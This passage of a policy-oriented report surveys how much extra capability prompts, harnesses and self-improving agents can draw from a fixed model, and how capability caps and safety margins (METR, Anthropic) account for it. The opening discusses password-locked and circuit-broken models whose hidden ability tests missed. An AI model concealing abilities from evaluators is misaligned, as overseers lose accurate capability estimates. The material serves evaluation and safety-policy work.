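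These attempts may still not have recovered the model's full ability. No method got the circuit-broken instruct model above 39.2%, while its password-locked counterpart reached more than 50%. If circuit breaking hid the ability without destroying it, the tests missed roughly a quarter of what the model could do. The researchers knew in advance that there was an ability to find, but someone testing a real capped model would see a score of 39% and have no particular reason to keep looking.

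## Harnesses written and improved by AI models

Human engineers built most of the harnesses compared so far, often over many months. But a harness is ordinary code, so a model that can program can also write one, and a capped model could work on its own harness for years. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this work needs to be automated because each model behaves differently and needs its own harness, and human engineers can't keep up with the number of new models.

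A coding agent usually improves a harness in a loop, without changing the weights of the model inside the harness. The agent reads the harness's code and the records of tasks on which it failed. It looks for the cause of the failures, edits the code and runs the new version on a set of development tasks. A program stores the new version with its score, and the next round usually starts from one of the better versions.

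### Crude and polished starting points

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent that had a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the program picked earlier versions of the agent, favouring those that scored well and had produced few working successors. Each chosen version studied the logs of its own test runs, proposed a feature and wrote it into its own code. The program kept any new version that could still edit code, even if its score had dropped, because a later version might build on it.

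The agent gave itself an editor that could show selected lines and replace single passages. It also started making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best one. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a second experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agent's code while o3-mini solved tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a lot in API fees.

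Choosing the best of many versions exaggerates the gain. The winning Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks the program used to choose it, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The 50.0% score on SWE-bench may be too high for the same reason.

Later methods are faster. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that a self-modifying agent running on a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, raised its score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2% in less than two days. A rival method with the same starting agent and testing budget reached 77.9%.

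The gain was much smaller when the search started from harnesses that people had already refined. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code running Opus 4.6 wrote harnesses for several models. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the better of the two starting harnesses scored 74.7% with Opus 4.6, and the best new one scored 76.4%. That gain amounts to one or two of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and the search had used the same tasks. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the score rose from 33.7% to 37.6%.

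This fits the pattern in the coding benchmarks, where most large gains came from fixing a harness that had limited the model. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent had to rewrite a whole file to change one line. The harnesses that Lee and colleagues started with had no such obvious fault.

### What the models change

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the company Scale to compare how well models write harnesses. In each of 105 runs on five benchmarks, a coding agent could test its changes up to eight times. The system then chose the version that did best on validation tasks and scored it on test tasks the agent had never seen.

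On three benchmarks that depend on tools, such as searching for facts or handling simulated customer requests, the best set-ups improved average scores by about 8% to 9%. The best single versions did far better, and one raised the score on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 4.3-fold. Anyone who saw only that version would badly overestimate a typical run. Scores on GPQA and MATH, which mostly test reasoning, showed almost no improvement.

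The coding agents nearly always tried changing the prompt first and seldom redesigned how the harness worked. On the tool tasks, they usually found their best version in the first half of a run, so longer runs of the same kind would probably have added little.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains when mostly stronger models wrote harnesses for weaker ones. The tasks came from four benchmarks about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each harness-writer got 195 questions with answers, and the researchers tested its harness on 3,900 questions in total. Over 72 runs, every kind of harness-writer improved on the plain model's results. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average from 49% to 91%.

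Most of this gain came from giving the weaker model less to do. The harnesses sorted questions by type and sent each type to its own procedure, enforced a strict answer format, and moved unreliable reasoning into ordinary code. For example, a program can keep a list of who was in the room when an object moved, so the model does not have to. The questions in one benchmark, BigToM, were so regular that the harness-writers found rules that gave the answers. Such rules raise the score on BigToM but would be useless in a real conversation. Qian and colleagues think the gains on the other three benchmarks reflect a real reduction in the reasoning the model had to do. The remaining errors were mostly on questions about beliefs nested several levels deep and on inferring goals from actions.

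### Other models and unfamiliar tasks

Some of these improvements carry over well to other models and benchmarks, since a better editor, for example, helps with almost any programming task. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. On Polyglot, which was not used to develop it, the agent scored 28.9%, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself.

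The agent developed on Polyglot carried over much less. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, and it scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the original agent's 20.0%. Its features may have mainly made up for o3-mini's weaknesses. Ursekar and colleagues also found that improvements often failed to carry over between models.

Lee and colleagues found modest but fairly broad transfer. On three text-classification datasets, their harness scored 48.6% on held-out examples, compared with 40.9% for the best harness designed by people. On nine new datasets, its lead shrank from 7.7 points to 2.9. Another of their harnesses looked up similar solved problems before the model attempted an olympiad problem. It raised the average score of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%, although the search that produced the harness had used only one of them. An ordinary keyword search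 for similar problems provided 3.4 points of that 4.7-point gain.

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, ran a more demanding test on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules players have to discover. They tested seven models, two of them at two reasoning settings, and repeated each set-up three times. Each model wrote a complete harness from a nearly empty folder and played five development games in it. It then received the scores and records and could revise the code, and it did this twice without human help. The researchers ran all 81 versions on the five development games and on twenty others that the models had not seen while writing the code, which made 2,025 evaluations. (EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) calls these versions "model snapshots", but only the harness code changed.)

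Two revisions raised the average score on the twenty unfamiliar games by 2.80 points, from 24.5 to 27.3. The 95% interval runs from −1.44 to +7.35, so the revisions may have had no average benefit or a useful one. They raised the average score on the development games by 8.42 points. Both sets of games started at about the same level, so roughly two thirds of the development gain did not carry over to the unfamiliar games.

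The average combines large gains and large losses. One harness by GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 20.4 to 53.6 points on the unfamiliar games, while another fell from 27.9 to 12.7. The researchers repeated both comparisons three times and found a change in the same direction each time. The models could have kept their old code, but they changed it in all 54 revisions. Choosing whichever version did best on the development games would have raised the average gain to 4.53 points (0.81 to 8.68). Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

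The models also left a lot of room for improvement. Opus 5's revised harnesses averaged 40.0 points at its higher reasoning setting. Tycho, a harness developed under human direction, scored 100 on every public game with the same model and setting. Tycho's developers had used all of these games to choose among designs, so its advantage might be smaller on new games. Opus 5's harnesses called the model about 18 times per game, while Tycho called it about 600 times. The instructions had asked for economical harnesses, and Opus 5 may have limited the number of calls too much.

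Lehmann and Vahdati cite other work with mixed results. In a test called SEAGym, success on test tasks fell by 14.5 points over 40 attempted updates, 39 of which ran to completion. A method called RRSI improved results on new tasks over 20 to 40 rounds. It limited the size of edits and accepted a new version only if the improvement was large enough to outweigh the noise and the cost. How the loop decides which versions to keep may therefore matter as much as the model's skill at writing them.

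### Could the loop feed itself?

If a better harness also makes the model better at writing harnesses, each round could make the next one more productive. Suppose the first round adds g points and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is below 1, the total gain over many rounds approaches

g / (1 − r).

With a first gain of 10 points and r = 0.5, the total is 20 points. If r is 1 or more, the gains continue until the harness gets as much out of the weights as any harness can. The value of r depends on whether improvements on ordinary tasks carry over to writing harnesses.

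The Darwin Gödel Machine provides the most direct evidence. Its best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench and 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks when improved versions modified themselves, compared with 39.0% and 28.0% when the original agent wrote every new version. The improved agents also broke their own code less often. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the new versions could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent wrote them.

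This shows that the improved agents were better at writing harnesses, but probably not that the process would keep accelerating. The original agent wrote harnesses poorly because it had to overwrite whole files, and that fault can be corrected only once. A fixed writer with a good file-editing tool might have done as well as the self-modifying one. In another variant, agents modified themselves but the program always continued from the highest-scoring version. It reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench, about the same as with the fixed writer, so keeping a varied archive seems to have been as important as self-modification. The program that managed the archive and chose the parent agents was never modified.

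Other results confirm that a model's own harness affects how well it writes harnesses. In Ursekar and colleagues' tests, Claude Code improved average scores by 3% on its own and by 8% with tools for inspecting past runs and returning to earlier versions. Lee and colleagues found that the typical classification harness scored 50.0% on the search tasks when the model writing it could read full records of earlier attempts, but 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. People designed these aids, though, and neither study had the model improve its own writing tools and then use them to write better harnesses. Lehmann and Vahdati also kept the writer's harness fixed, so their study can't show whether the gains would accelerate.

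A harness that helps greatly with one kind of work may do little for another. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a model can save new notes, skills and prompts for later use. It scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The researchers also had three models look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps, a task closer to real AI research. On this task, the difference between Prime Agent and another harness was small compared with the noise in the experiment.

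Noise also makes small improvements hard to detect. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times on the twenty games, its scores had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. If two versions both vary that much, a version that is truly 2.8 points better will score lower in about three out of ten comparisons. A loop that compares single runs will therefore discard many good changes and keep some bad ones. Repeated runs would help, but running every version ten times would have added about $145,000 to a study that cost about $18,000. Cheaper computation would make this less of an obstacle.

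### Writing for itself or for a weaker model

When a stronger model writes a better harness for a weaker one, it contributes knowledge that the weaker model may lack. This resembles distillation, except that the knowledge goes into code instead of weights. The strongest model under a cap would have no stronger model to help it, so the most relevant evidence for it comes from models working on their own harnesses.

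| Study | Harness-writer | Model inside | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Same | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Lee and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 74.7% | 76.4% |
| Lehmann and Vahdati, unfamiliar games | Seven models | Same | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
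| Lee and colleagues, text classification | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | 40.9% | 48.6% |
| Qian and colleagues, best harness | Various models | GPT-5.4-mini | 49% | 91% |

Models can clearly improve their own harnesses, but the only large gain in the top half of the table started from a crude agent. Qian and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini write harnesses, so even that small model apparently wrote one that raised its own score.

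A harness written by a stronger model doesn't always help a weaker one much. When Lehmann and Vahdati had two weaker GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, play in harnesses written by Sol, they scored only 1 to 6 points higher than in their own. In the story benchmarks, code could do much of the reasoning for the weaker model, but in an unfamiliar game the model still has to work out the rules. A harness written by a weaker model can also greatly lower a strong model's score. Sol scored about 25 points lower in harnesses written by the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 than in its own.

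A model's skill at solving tasks is also an imperfect guide to its skill at writing harnesses. In Ursekar and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote better harnesses for the customer-service tasks than the larger Opus 4.5. *Harness Self-Evolution*, a set of notes on this research, warns against assuming that the best model at solving tasks is also the best at improving its own harness, and recommends measuring separately how well a model updates a harness and how much the model benefits from the update. A regulator who measured only how well a capped model solves tasks could misjudge how much the model might improve its own harness.

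Under a cap, the strongest permitted model could still write harnesses for weaker ones. That could bring older and cheaper models, including open-weight ones, closer to the capped level. A developer might also have a stronger unreleased model when the cap takes effect. If that model had already written a harness for the capped one, the harness would keep working after the developer shut the stronger model down.

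## Estimates of the total gain and of the headroom left

The gains described so far are measured in different units, such as percentage points, time horizons and game scores. Even five points on a medical exam and five points on a set of coding tasks may be very different improvements, so adding the gains up would mean little. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues addressed this by estimating how much extra training computation would have produced each gain.

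### How compute-equivalent gain works

Take a model trained with an amount of computation C, and measure its score with an enhancement such as a new prompt or tool. Then estimate C′, the amount of computation needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is

C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much as five times the training computation would have.

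Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they looked for suitable pairs of models in other people's results. Often they knew only that a small model with an enhancement had beaten a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain. In other cases they assumed that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training computation. For example, a better way of training a model to check mathematical solutions raised a score by 8 points, while 200 times as much training computation had raised it by 20. The gain is then equivalent to multiplying training computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

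Three entries from their survey show how the method works:

| Enhancement | Comparison | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Small model with tools beat GPT-3 | Over 20x | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Helped a mid-sized PaLM more than growing to full size | About 9x | None | 10x |
| LATS agent | GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 | Over 10x | None | About 80x |

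Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computation to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. On general question answering, the gain was estimated to match only about a 7-fold increase in training computation, and on translation the model hardly improved, even though it had a translator. GPT-3 also belonged to a different family of models, so some of the difference may not be due to tools.

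The figure for chain of thought comes from two sets of mathematics problems, where worked examples in the prompt helped a PaLM model with 62 billion weights more than increasing its size to 540 billion did. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so the increase helped less than it should have, which makes the worked examples look better by comparison. Davidson and colleagues got much lower estimates from newer models.

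LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) has a model try several possible next steps, rate the results, and continue from the most promising ones, using notes on what went wrong in earlier attempts. The comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 using LATS was made on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train either model, so the tenfold difference is an outside estimate. The result also depends on which GPT-4 score is used. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, collected four, ranging from 67% to 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, clearly beating three and tying with the fourth.

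LATS's developers also told Lifland and colleagues that the running cost was about 168 times that of a single answer, twice the figure in the table. With a budget that large, repeated attempts can raise scores substantially even without clever search. An earlier OpenAI coding model solved 47.0% of the HumanEval problems in one attempt and 92.1% in at least one of 100 attempts. METR left LATS out of its study of GPT-4 agents because LATS relies on feedback after each attempt and METR's tasks allow only one submission.

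Across their survey, Davidson and colleagues typically found gains of 5x to 30x on the relevant benchmarks. The one-time cost was always less than about 10% of the pretraining cost, and most of the enhancements did not make the model more expensive to run.

### What the unit leaves out

A very large gain can mean that extra training computation barely improves performance on the task. In the example above, the checking method added 8 points and 200 times the computation added 20. If the extra computation had added only 5 points, the same 8-point improvement would count as a gain of about 4,800x. Something similar happened with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific text. The logarithmic formula gave a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning and majority voting on one mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues thought such numbers were implausible and attributed them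 to the formula.

The measure works worst for harnesses, because a model without one cannot open a web page or run a program, however much computation went into its training. On many agent tasks there is therefore no C′ to estimate. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for most of the agents they reviewed. They suggested comparing agents with each other, but few such comparisons existed at the time.

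The published results behind these estimates probably also overstate the gains from the enhancements, because researchers tend to report tasks where their method does well. A gain on one benchmark may not extend to others, whereas more pretraining usually helps with almost everything.

The gain can also change with the size of the model. Chain of thought, for instance, made the smallest models worse. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore replaces the single multiplier with a function f(C), where an improved method using computation C/f(C) matches the old method using C. A figure such as 9x is the function's value at one level of computation, and the value may be much higher or lower for a model trained with a thousand times as much computation.

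Most of the survey's results come from GPT-3, PaLM and their contemporaries, which are now very old models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that nearly all the enhancements date from 2022 and 2023. There does not seem to be a similar survey of recent models. The nearest thing is Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), which estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining to match o1 on graduate-level science questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

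The estimate of a tenfold gain doesn't apply to fixed weights, because part of that gain came from o1's reinforcement learning. That part would be available only under a cap that allowed further post-training.

Controlled experiments would be better evidence than published scores. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes some that use the same unit. The researchers trained a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million weights, with and without various improvements, and compared how much computation each version needed to predict text equally well. But these improvements were to the training process, so they couldn't be applied to a model that was already trained. Experiments of the same quality on prompts, tools and harnesses would be much more informative about a capped model.

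### Combining gains and converting them into years

Two enhancements that each give a 5x gain will give 25x together if they work independently, but only 5x if they do the same job. The prompting comparison in *ReasonLab* suggested that two prompts that both get a model to write out its working are close to the second case. Most pairs probably fall in between. Davidson and colleagues suspect that each further enhancement for the same task adds less, but few of the studies they found had measured enhancements both separately and together.

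Lifland and colleagues handle the cases in between by multiplying the larger gain by the smaller one raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.6, two gains of 5x combine to 5 × 5^0.6, or about 13x.

A compute-equivalent gain can also be expressed as a length of time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the computation used to train the leading models grows by 4 to 5 times a year. If it grows by a factor r each year, a gain of G equals

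ln(G) / ln(r)

years of growth. With r = 5, a gain of 5x equals one year and a gain of 20x equals about 1.9 years. These figures apply only to the tasks that the enhancement helps with. Toolformer was worth almost two years on arithmetic and nothing on translation.

They also leave out better training algorithms, which let developers get more from the same computation. These improvements add to the capability gained in each year of development, so a given gain is equivalent to less development time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that training becomes about 3 to 4 times as efficient each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a far higher figure.

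| Assumed yearly progress | Time equal to a 5x gain | Time equal to a 20x gain |
|---|---|---|
| Computation only (5x) | 1 year | 1.9 years |
| Computation and algorithms improving 3x a year (15x) | 7 months | 13 months |
| Computation and algorithms improving 60x a year (300x) | 3 months | 6 months |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic about enhancements. MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers learn to reach an existing level of performance with less training compute, which may be easier than reaching a new level. Because the figure comes from the scores of released models, it already includes some of the gains from better post-training. The analysis also weights performance levels subjectively.

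Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times as much effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, moves a model up by about one standard deviation on tests that people take. The estimate is based partly on the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and its uncertainty is large. It implies that a 5x gain would move a model from the middle of the human range to about the 76th percentile, and a 20x gain to about the 90th. For a model capped at the level of a typical professional, a 20x gain would therefore be a serious change if it applied across all the model's work, but not if it applied only to arithmetic.

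### The Alignment Forum forecast

In March 2024 Lifland and colleagues published their forecast on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They wanted to help an organisation called SaferAI assess the risk from models whose weights had been published or stolen. People keep enhancing such a model while its base stays the same, much as they would with a capped model.

They counted any enhancement that costs at most 10% as much as the original training and makes the model at most 100 times as expensive to run. For each one, they started from the published gains and guessed what it would be worth on an "average task". WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to use a web browser, was very good at answering questions but less useful for other work, so they multiplied its 20x gain on questions by two fifths to get 8x. For chain of thought, they chose 3x as a compromise between the 9x in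 the original paper and about 1.5x in newer data.

They then combined the enhancements within each of five categories: tools, prompts, harnesses, methods for choosing among answers, and fine-tuning data. To combine the categories, they sorted the five totals from largest to smallest and calculated

C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴),

where M says how well the categories combine. At M = 1 they would multiply fully, and at M = 0 only the largest would count. The researchers chose M = 0.6, partly by checking whether a few combinations looked about right.

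The resulting total grew about tenfold each year. With other values of M that they considered defensible, from 0.3 to 0.8, the growth ranged from about 4x to 40x a year. They gave no median or probabilities, so this is a range of assumptions rather than a confidence interval. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements improve efficiency by 3x a year, which is below the bottom of that range.

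Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that much of this was guesswork and asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. They called the "average task" ill-defined. They also had not held the running cost constant, so part of the trend came from people using more computation on each answer. But they had probably missed many enhancements that nobody had measured in this unit, and they guessed that the two errors roughly cancelled.

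The total depends heavily on the choice of M. The five categories in their table had reached 169x, 161x, 45x, 44x and 16x by October 2023. With M = 0.6, the formula combines them into about 45,000x. M = 0.3 gives about 1,200x, and M = 0.8 gives over 2 million.

The middle figure, 45,000x, is hard to believe for a single model. By the estimates that Davidson and colleagues use, GPT-4 took about 65 times as much computation to train as GPT-3. A gain of 45,000x would therefore mean that GPT-3, with every enhancement known in 2023, could match an unenhanced model trained with hundreds of times as much computation as GPT-4. Lifland and colleagues themselves think it would be practically impossible to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming with enhancements alone, which would limit the total gain on that task to less than 10,000x.

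The trend probably combines gains from different models, and no single model could have had all of them. Researchers tested most new enhancements on newer and larger models, and many enhancements work only on those. Lifland and colleagues expected diminishing returns for any one model but could not confirm this from their data, because researchers rarely try new methods on old models.

If the tenfold rate had continued from March 2024, a model frozen then would by now have gained another factor of about 400 from outside improvements. There is no sign of gains that large for well-trained models, at least on coding tasks. Claude Opus 5, for example, did about as well in a year-old release of Claude Code as in the current one. The forecast looks better if post-training counts as an enhancement. Epoch AI estimates that training models to reason was worth about 10x on mathematics and science,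 and this training arrived within a year of the forecast. Early training of this kind may well have cost less than 10% as much as pretraining, which would meet the forecast's definition of an enhancement. Developers have since scaled it up so much that it may no longer meet that definition.

Lifland and colleagues recommended that later work measure raw performance directly instead of relying on compute-equivalent gain, especially over long periods. That was good advice, since compute-equivalent gain can become enormous simply because more training computation stops helping with a task.

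### The case for a large overhang

A capability overhang is ability that a model already has but nobody has yet found a way to use. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote an early statement of the idea a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 (quoted in Willison, 2023). Clark thought that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do, and that people would discover it over the following years.

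Chain-of-thought prompting, described in the section on prompts, is the best historical evidence for this view. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on about a thousand examples later had a similar effect.

Scher, a MIRI researcher writing in a personal capacity, extends the argument with a hypothetical claim that today's best models could automate 95% of current AI research tasks if a strong team spent four years working on the models, with a tenth of the computation used for pretraining. Scher thinks that most people who worry about AI risk would call this claim false, but that nobody has a way to show that it is. Testing it would take years of work with one model, using every kind of prompt, harness and fine-tuning, as well as methods that don't exist yet.

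Nobody does that work at the moment because people switch within months to a new model that does better with no extra effort. The tasks that developers care about also change every couple of years, for example from chat to programming agents. Scher suggests that the last models people fully explored were BERT, a 2018 language model, and ResNet-50, a 2015 image classifier, because thousands of researchers spent years working with them. If the training of new models paused, researchers would explore a current model that thoroughly for the first time. Scher considers it plausible that current models could then automate almost all of today's AI research without any new pretraining.

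This is a strong argument against confidence in any upper limit, but much weaker evidence that the hidden ability exists. We can't rule out either the 95% claim or a figure of 40%. The long study of BERT did not turn it into anything like GPT-3.

Scher also reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company's models from GPT-4o in 2024 until December 2025 all used the same pretrained model. If so, OpenAI improved one base for about 20 months, from a model that answered at once to models that could complete software tasks of more than two hours. This would show how much headroom a pretrained model can have, but also that a developer was working hard to use it up, as the other side of the debate would expect.

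### The case that good harnesses already get most of it

The opposing argument is that developers now do most of the elicitation themselves, before release. Reinforcement learning on a huge number of tasks with real tools explores far more approaches than people could by writing prompts, and it finds methods they might never think of. By the time outsiders get the model, it already uses most of its easily accessible ability on those kinds of task.

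The results under "METR's tests of GPT-4 and later models in different harnesses" mostly fit this, as does Liu and Han's finding that a very simple harness did about as well on coding tasks as an elaborate one. The companies that sell coding tools would profit from any large gain they found, so an easy one is unlikely to have gone unnoticed for long.

The remaining failures also look different from those of 2022. A model that can't fix a difficult bug in unfamiliar code often seems to have misunderstood the code, even though it had all the files and tools it needed. A better harness can give the model another try or a second opinion, but can't easily make it understand the code.

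Supporters of this view can accept that models do worse than they could on messy work with no clear measure of success, such as running a small business. Developers have put much less effort into training and harnesses for such work. One can estimate that gap by assuming that, with enough effort, a model would become as good at messy work as it already is at programming. This gives a useful rough limit only if programming is among the abilities developers have elicited best and nobody finds a method that improves programming too.

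The results under "Harness gains on the ARC puzzle benchmarks" are the hardest to reconcile with the view that competent harnesses capture most of a model's ability, because a searchable log greatly improved even harnesses that were already competent. The view therefore seems to hold for fairly short software tasks but to fail for at least some long, unfamiliar tasks.

### What the disagreement depends on

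Some of the dispute is about what should count as headroom. People who see little of it usually exclude gains that require enormous spending on each task, since a newer model would do the same work for less. Excluding them makes sense while new models keep arriving. Under a cap, there would be no newer model to switch to, and several years of falling prices might make these gains affordable for routine use.

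The two sides also disagree less about training than about harnesses. The arrival of reasoning models showed that existing pretrained models had a lot of unused potential, and it is hard to deny that further training might bring out more. It is unclear how much remains, since developers now spend much more on this kind of training.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* takes a position between the two and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". For example, fine-tuning a model on human demonstrations could understate its capability if it would do the task better with a strategy unlike a human's. This problem should grow as models approach and pass human level, because people will find it harder to demonstrate or recognise the best way of doing a task.

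A partial test would be to give a strong team a model that is a year or two old, along with every method known today, and see how close the model gets to current ones. The existing results are scattered and compare models released closer together. With Medprompt, GPT-4 Turbo matched GPT-4o on one medical exam, and a better harness closed part of the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Opus 4.6 with a searchable log scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning retained. But each result covers a single kind of task, and nobody had spent years working with any of the older models.

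## Safety margins and the design of a capability cap

Better elicitation may later make a current model more capable by an unknown amount, so keeping it below a dangerous level requires a safety margin. Testers measure what the model can do now, and the developer or regulator acts while the result is still some distance below the dangerous level. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer and suggest that protective measures could start at capability levels lower than those now considered hazardous.

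METR expects the later gains to come from two sources. The developer may keep improving the model before the next round of tests, and malicious or reckless outsiders may also improve it, particularly if they have stolen the weights.

### A worked example

Suppose regulators consider a model dangerous once it can complete 60% of a set of hazardous tasks, and a developer's model completes 45% of them in testing. Whether the 15-point margin is enough depends on the allowance for later gains. In METR's study of GPT-4 agents, better harnesses added roughly 8 points, with an uncertainty range of zero to about 16, and OpenAI's post-training added about 25.

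| Allowance for later gains | Possible later score | Test score at which regulators should act |
|---|---|---|
| Harness work, main estimate (8 points) | 53% | 52% |
| Harness work, high estimate (16 points) | 61% | 44% |
| Extensive post-training (25 points) | 70% | 35% |

The model passes with the first allowance and fails with the other two. Measurement error also matters. If the measured 45% could be off by 6 points, the true score may be as high as 51%, and another 8 points would bring it to 59%.

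The 25-point allowance suits a model that has had little post-training or that a new training method could still improve a lot. These figures may not hold for a test where a model starts near 0% or 100%.

### METR's example protocol

METR (2024) turned this reasoning into a procedure in an example protocol published on 15 March 2024. A developer tests its model, combines the results into one score, and then has to "adjust this score to account for additional scaling, elicitation or other factors". The adjustment could, for example, represent what the model might do after "n months of elicitation effort". The developer then compares the adjusted score with thresholds set in advance for particular actions, such as using the model internally, offering it to customers or training a larger one.

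The score is an early version of the time horizon. METR sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take people, from a few minutes to several weeks of work, with each level four times as long as the one before. It adds up the model's success rates on all seven levels to get a total L, and converts the total into hours:

H = 4ᴸ / 60.

One of METR's sample models succeeds on all the shortest tasks, half of those that take one to four hours, and none that take longer than 16 hours. Its success rates across the difficulty levels add up to about 3.3, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. If later elicitation raised its success rate by 10 percentage points on each of the five hardest levels, the total would rise by 0.5 and the horizon would double to 3.4 hours. A fairly small gain in success rates can therefore use up a safety margin that looks large when measured in hours.

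The protocol also sets a standard for the elicitation that testers do beforehand. They should keep improving prompts, harnesses and fine-tuning until another team could no longer "rapidly and predictably" raise the model's performance. The computing budget for each task should be at least twice the cost of paying a person to do it. If the uncertainty range around the score includes the threshold, the developer should run more tests or treat the model as dangerous.

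METR did not think it could defend a full set of thresholds, so it offered only a very conservative bound. If the measured horizon was below one hour, none of the listed actions seemed likely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer then trained a model with four times the computation. Current models are well past one hour, judging by METR's later and somewhat different measure.

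Once a model crosses a threshold, METR often recommends pausing to build better tests before taking more expensive measures. It also warns that developers would then face strong pressure to design new tests that give the result they want. This pressure would be a particular problem under a long cap, since regulators would need new tests every few years as harnesses changed, and someone would have to decide what counts as passing.

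### Anthropic's changing rules

Anthropic's policy once explicitly covered accumulated elicitation. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, required a comprehensive assessment of a new or existing model after at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. A model with fixed weights could therefore become due for testing simply because time had passed.

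Anthropic counted in months because it had no good way to measure how much elicitation had improved. But elicitation does not improve at a steady rate. Six months might pass without a useful advance, or they might include one like Symbolica's harness for the ARC-AGI-3 games, which greatly raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on the day the games were released. With testing on a fixed timetable, a jump like that could go undetected for almost six months.

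In the assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It counted a method as widely accessible if a moderately well-funded group could use it without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. The testers had to use a version of the model without safety training, because that training might hide abilities, and consider what an attacker could add with harnesses, fine-tuning and expert prompts. They also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve with further elicitation before the next assessment. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

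The policy included a safety margin in case someone stole the model, or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, in the months after the test. It gave no figure for that margin and described such effects as very difficult to estimate.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set a three-month testing interval and a sixfold buffer. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company doubled the interval in October 2024 because frequent testing left teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. It dropped the sixfold buffer at the same time, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise number.

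Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 24 February 2026, replaced the six-month trigger with Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public and some internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish another analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significant additional risks. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps this timetable.

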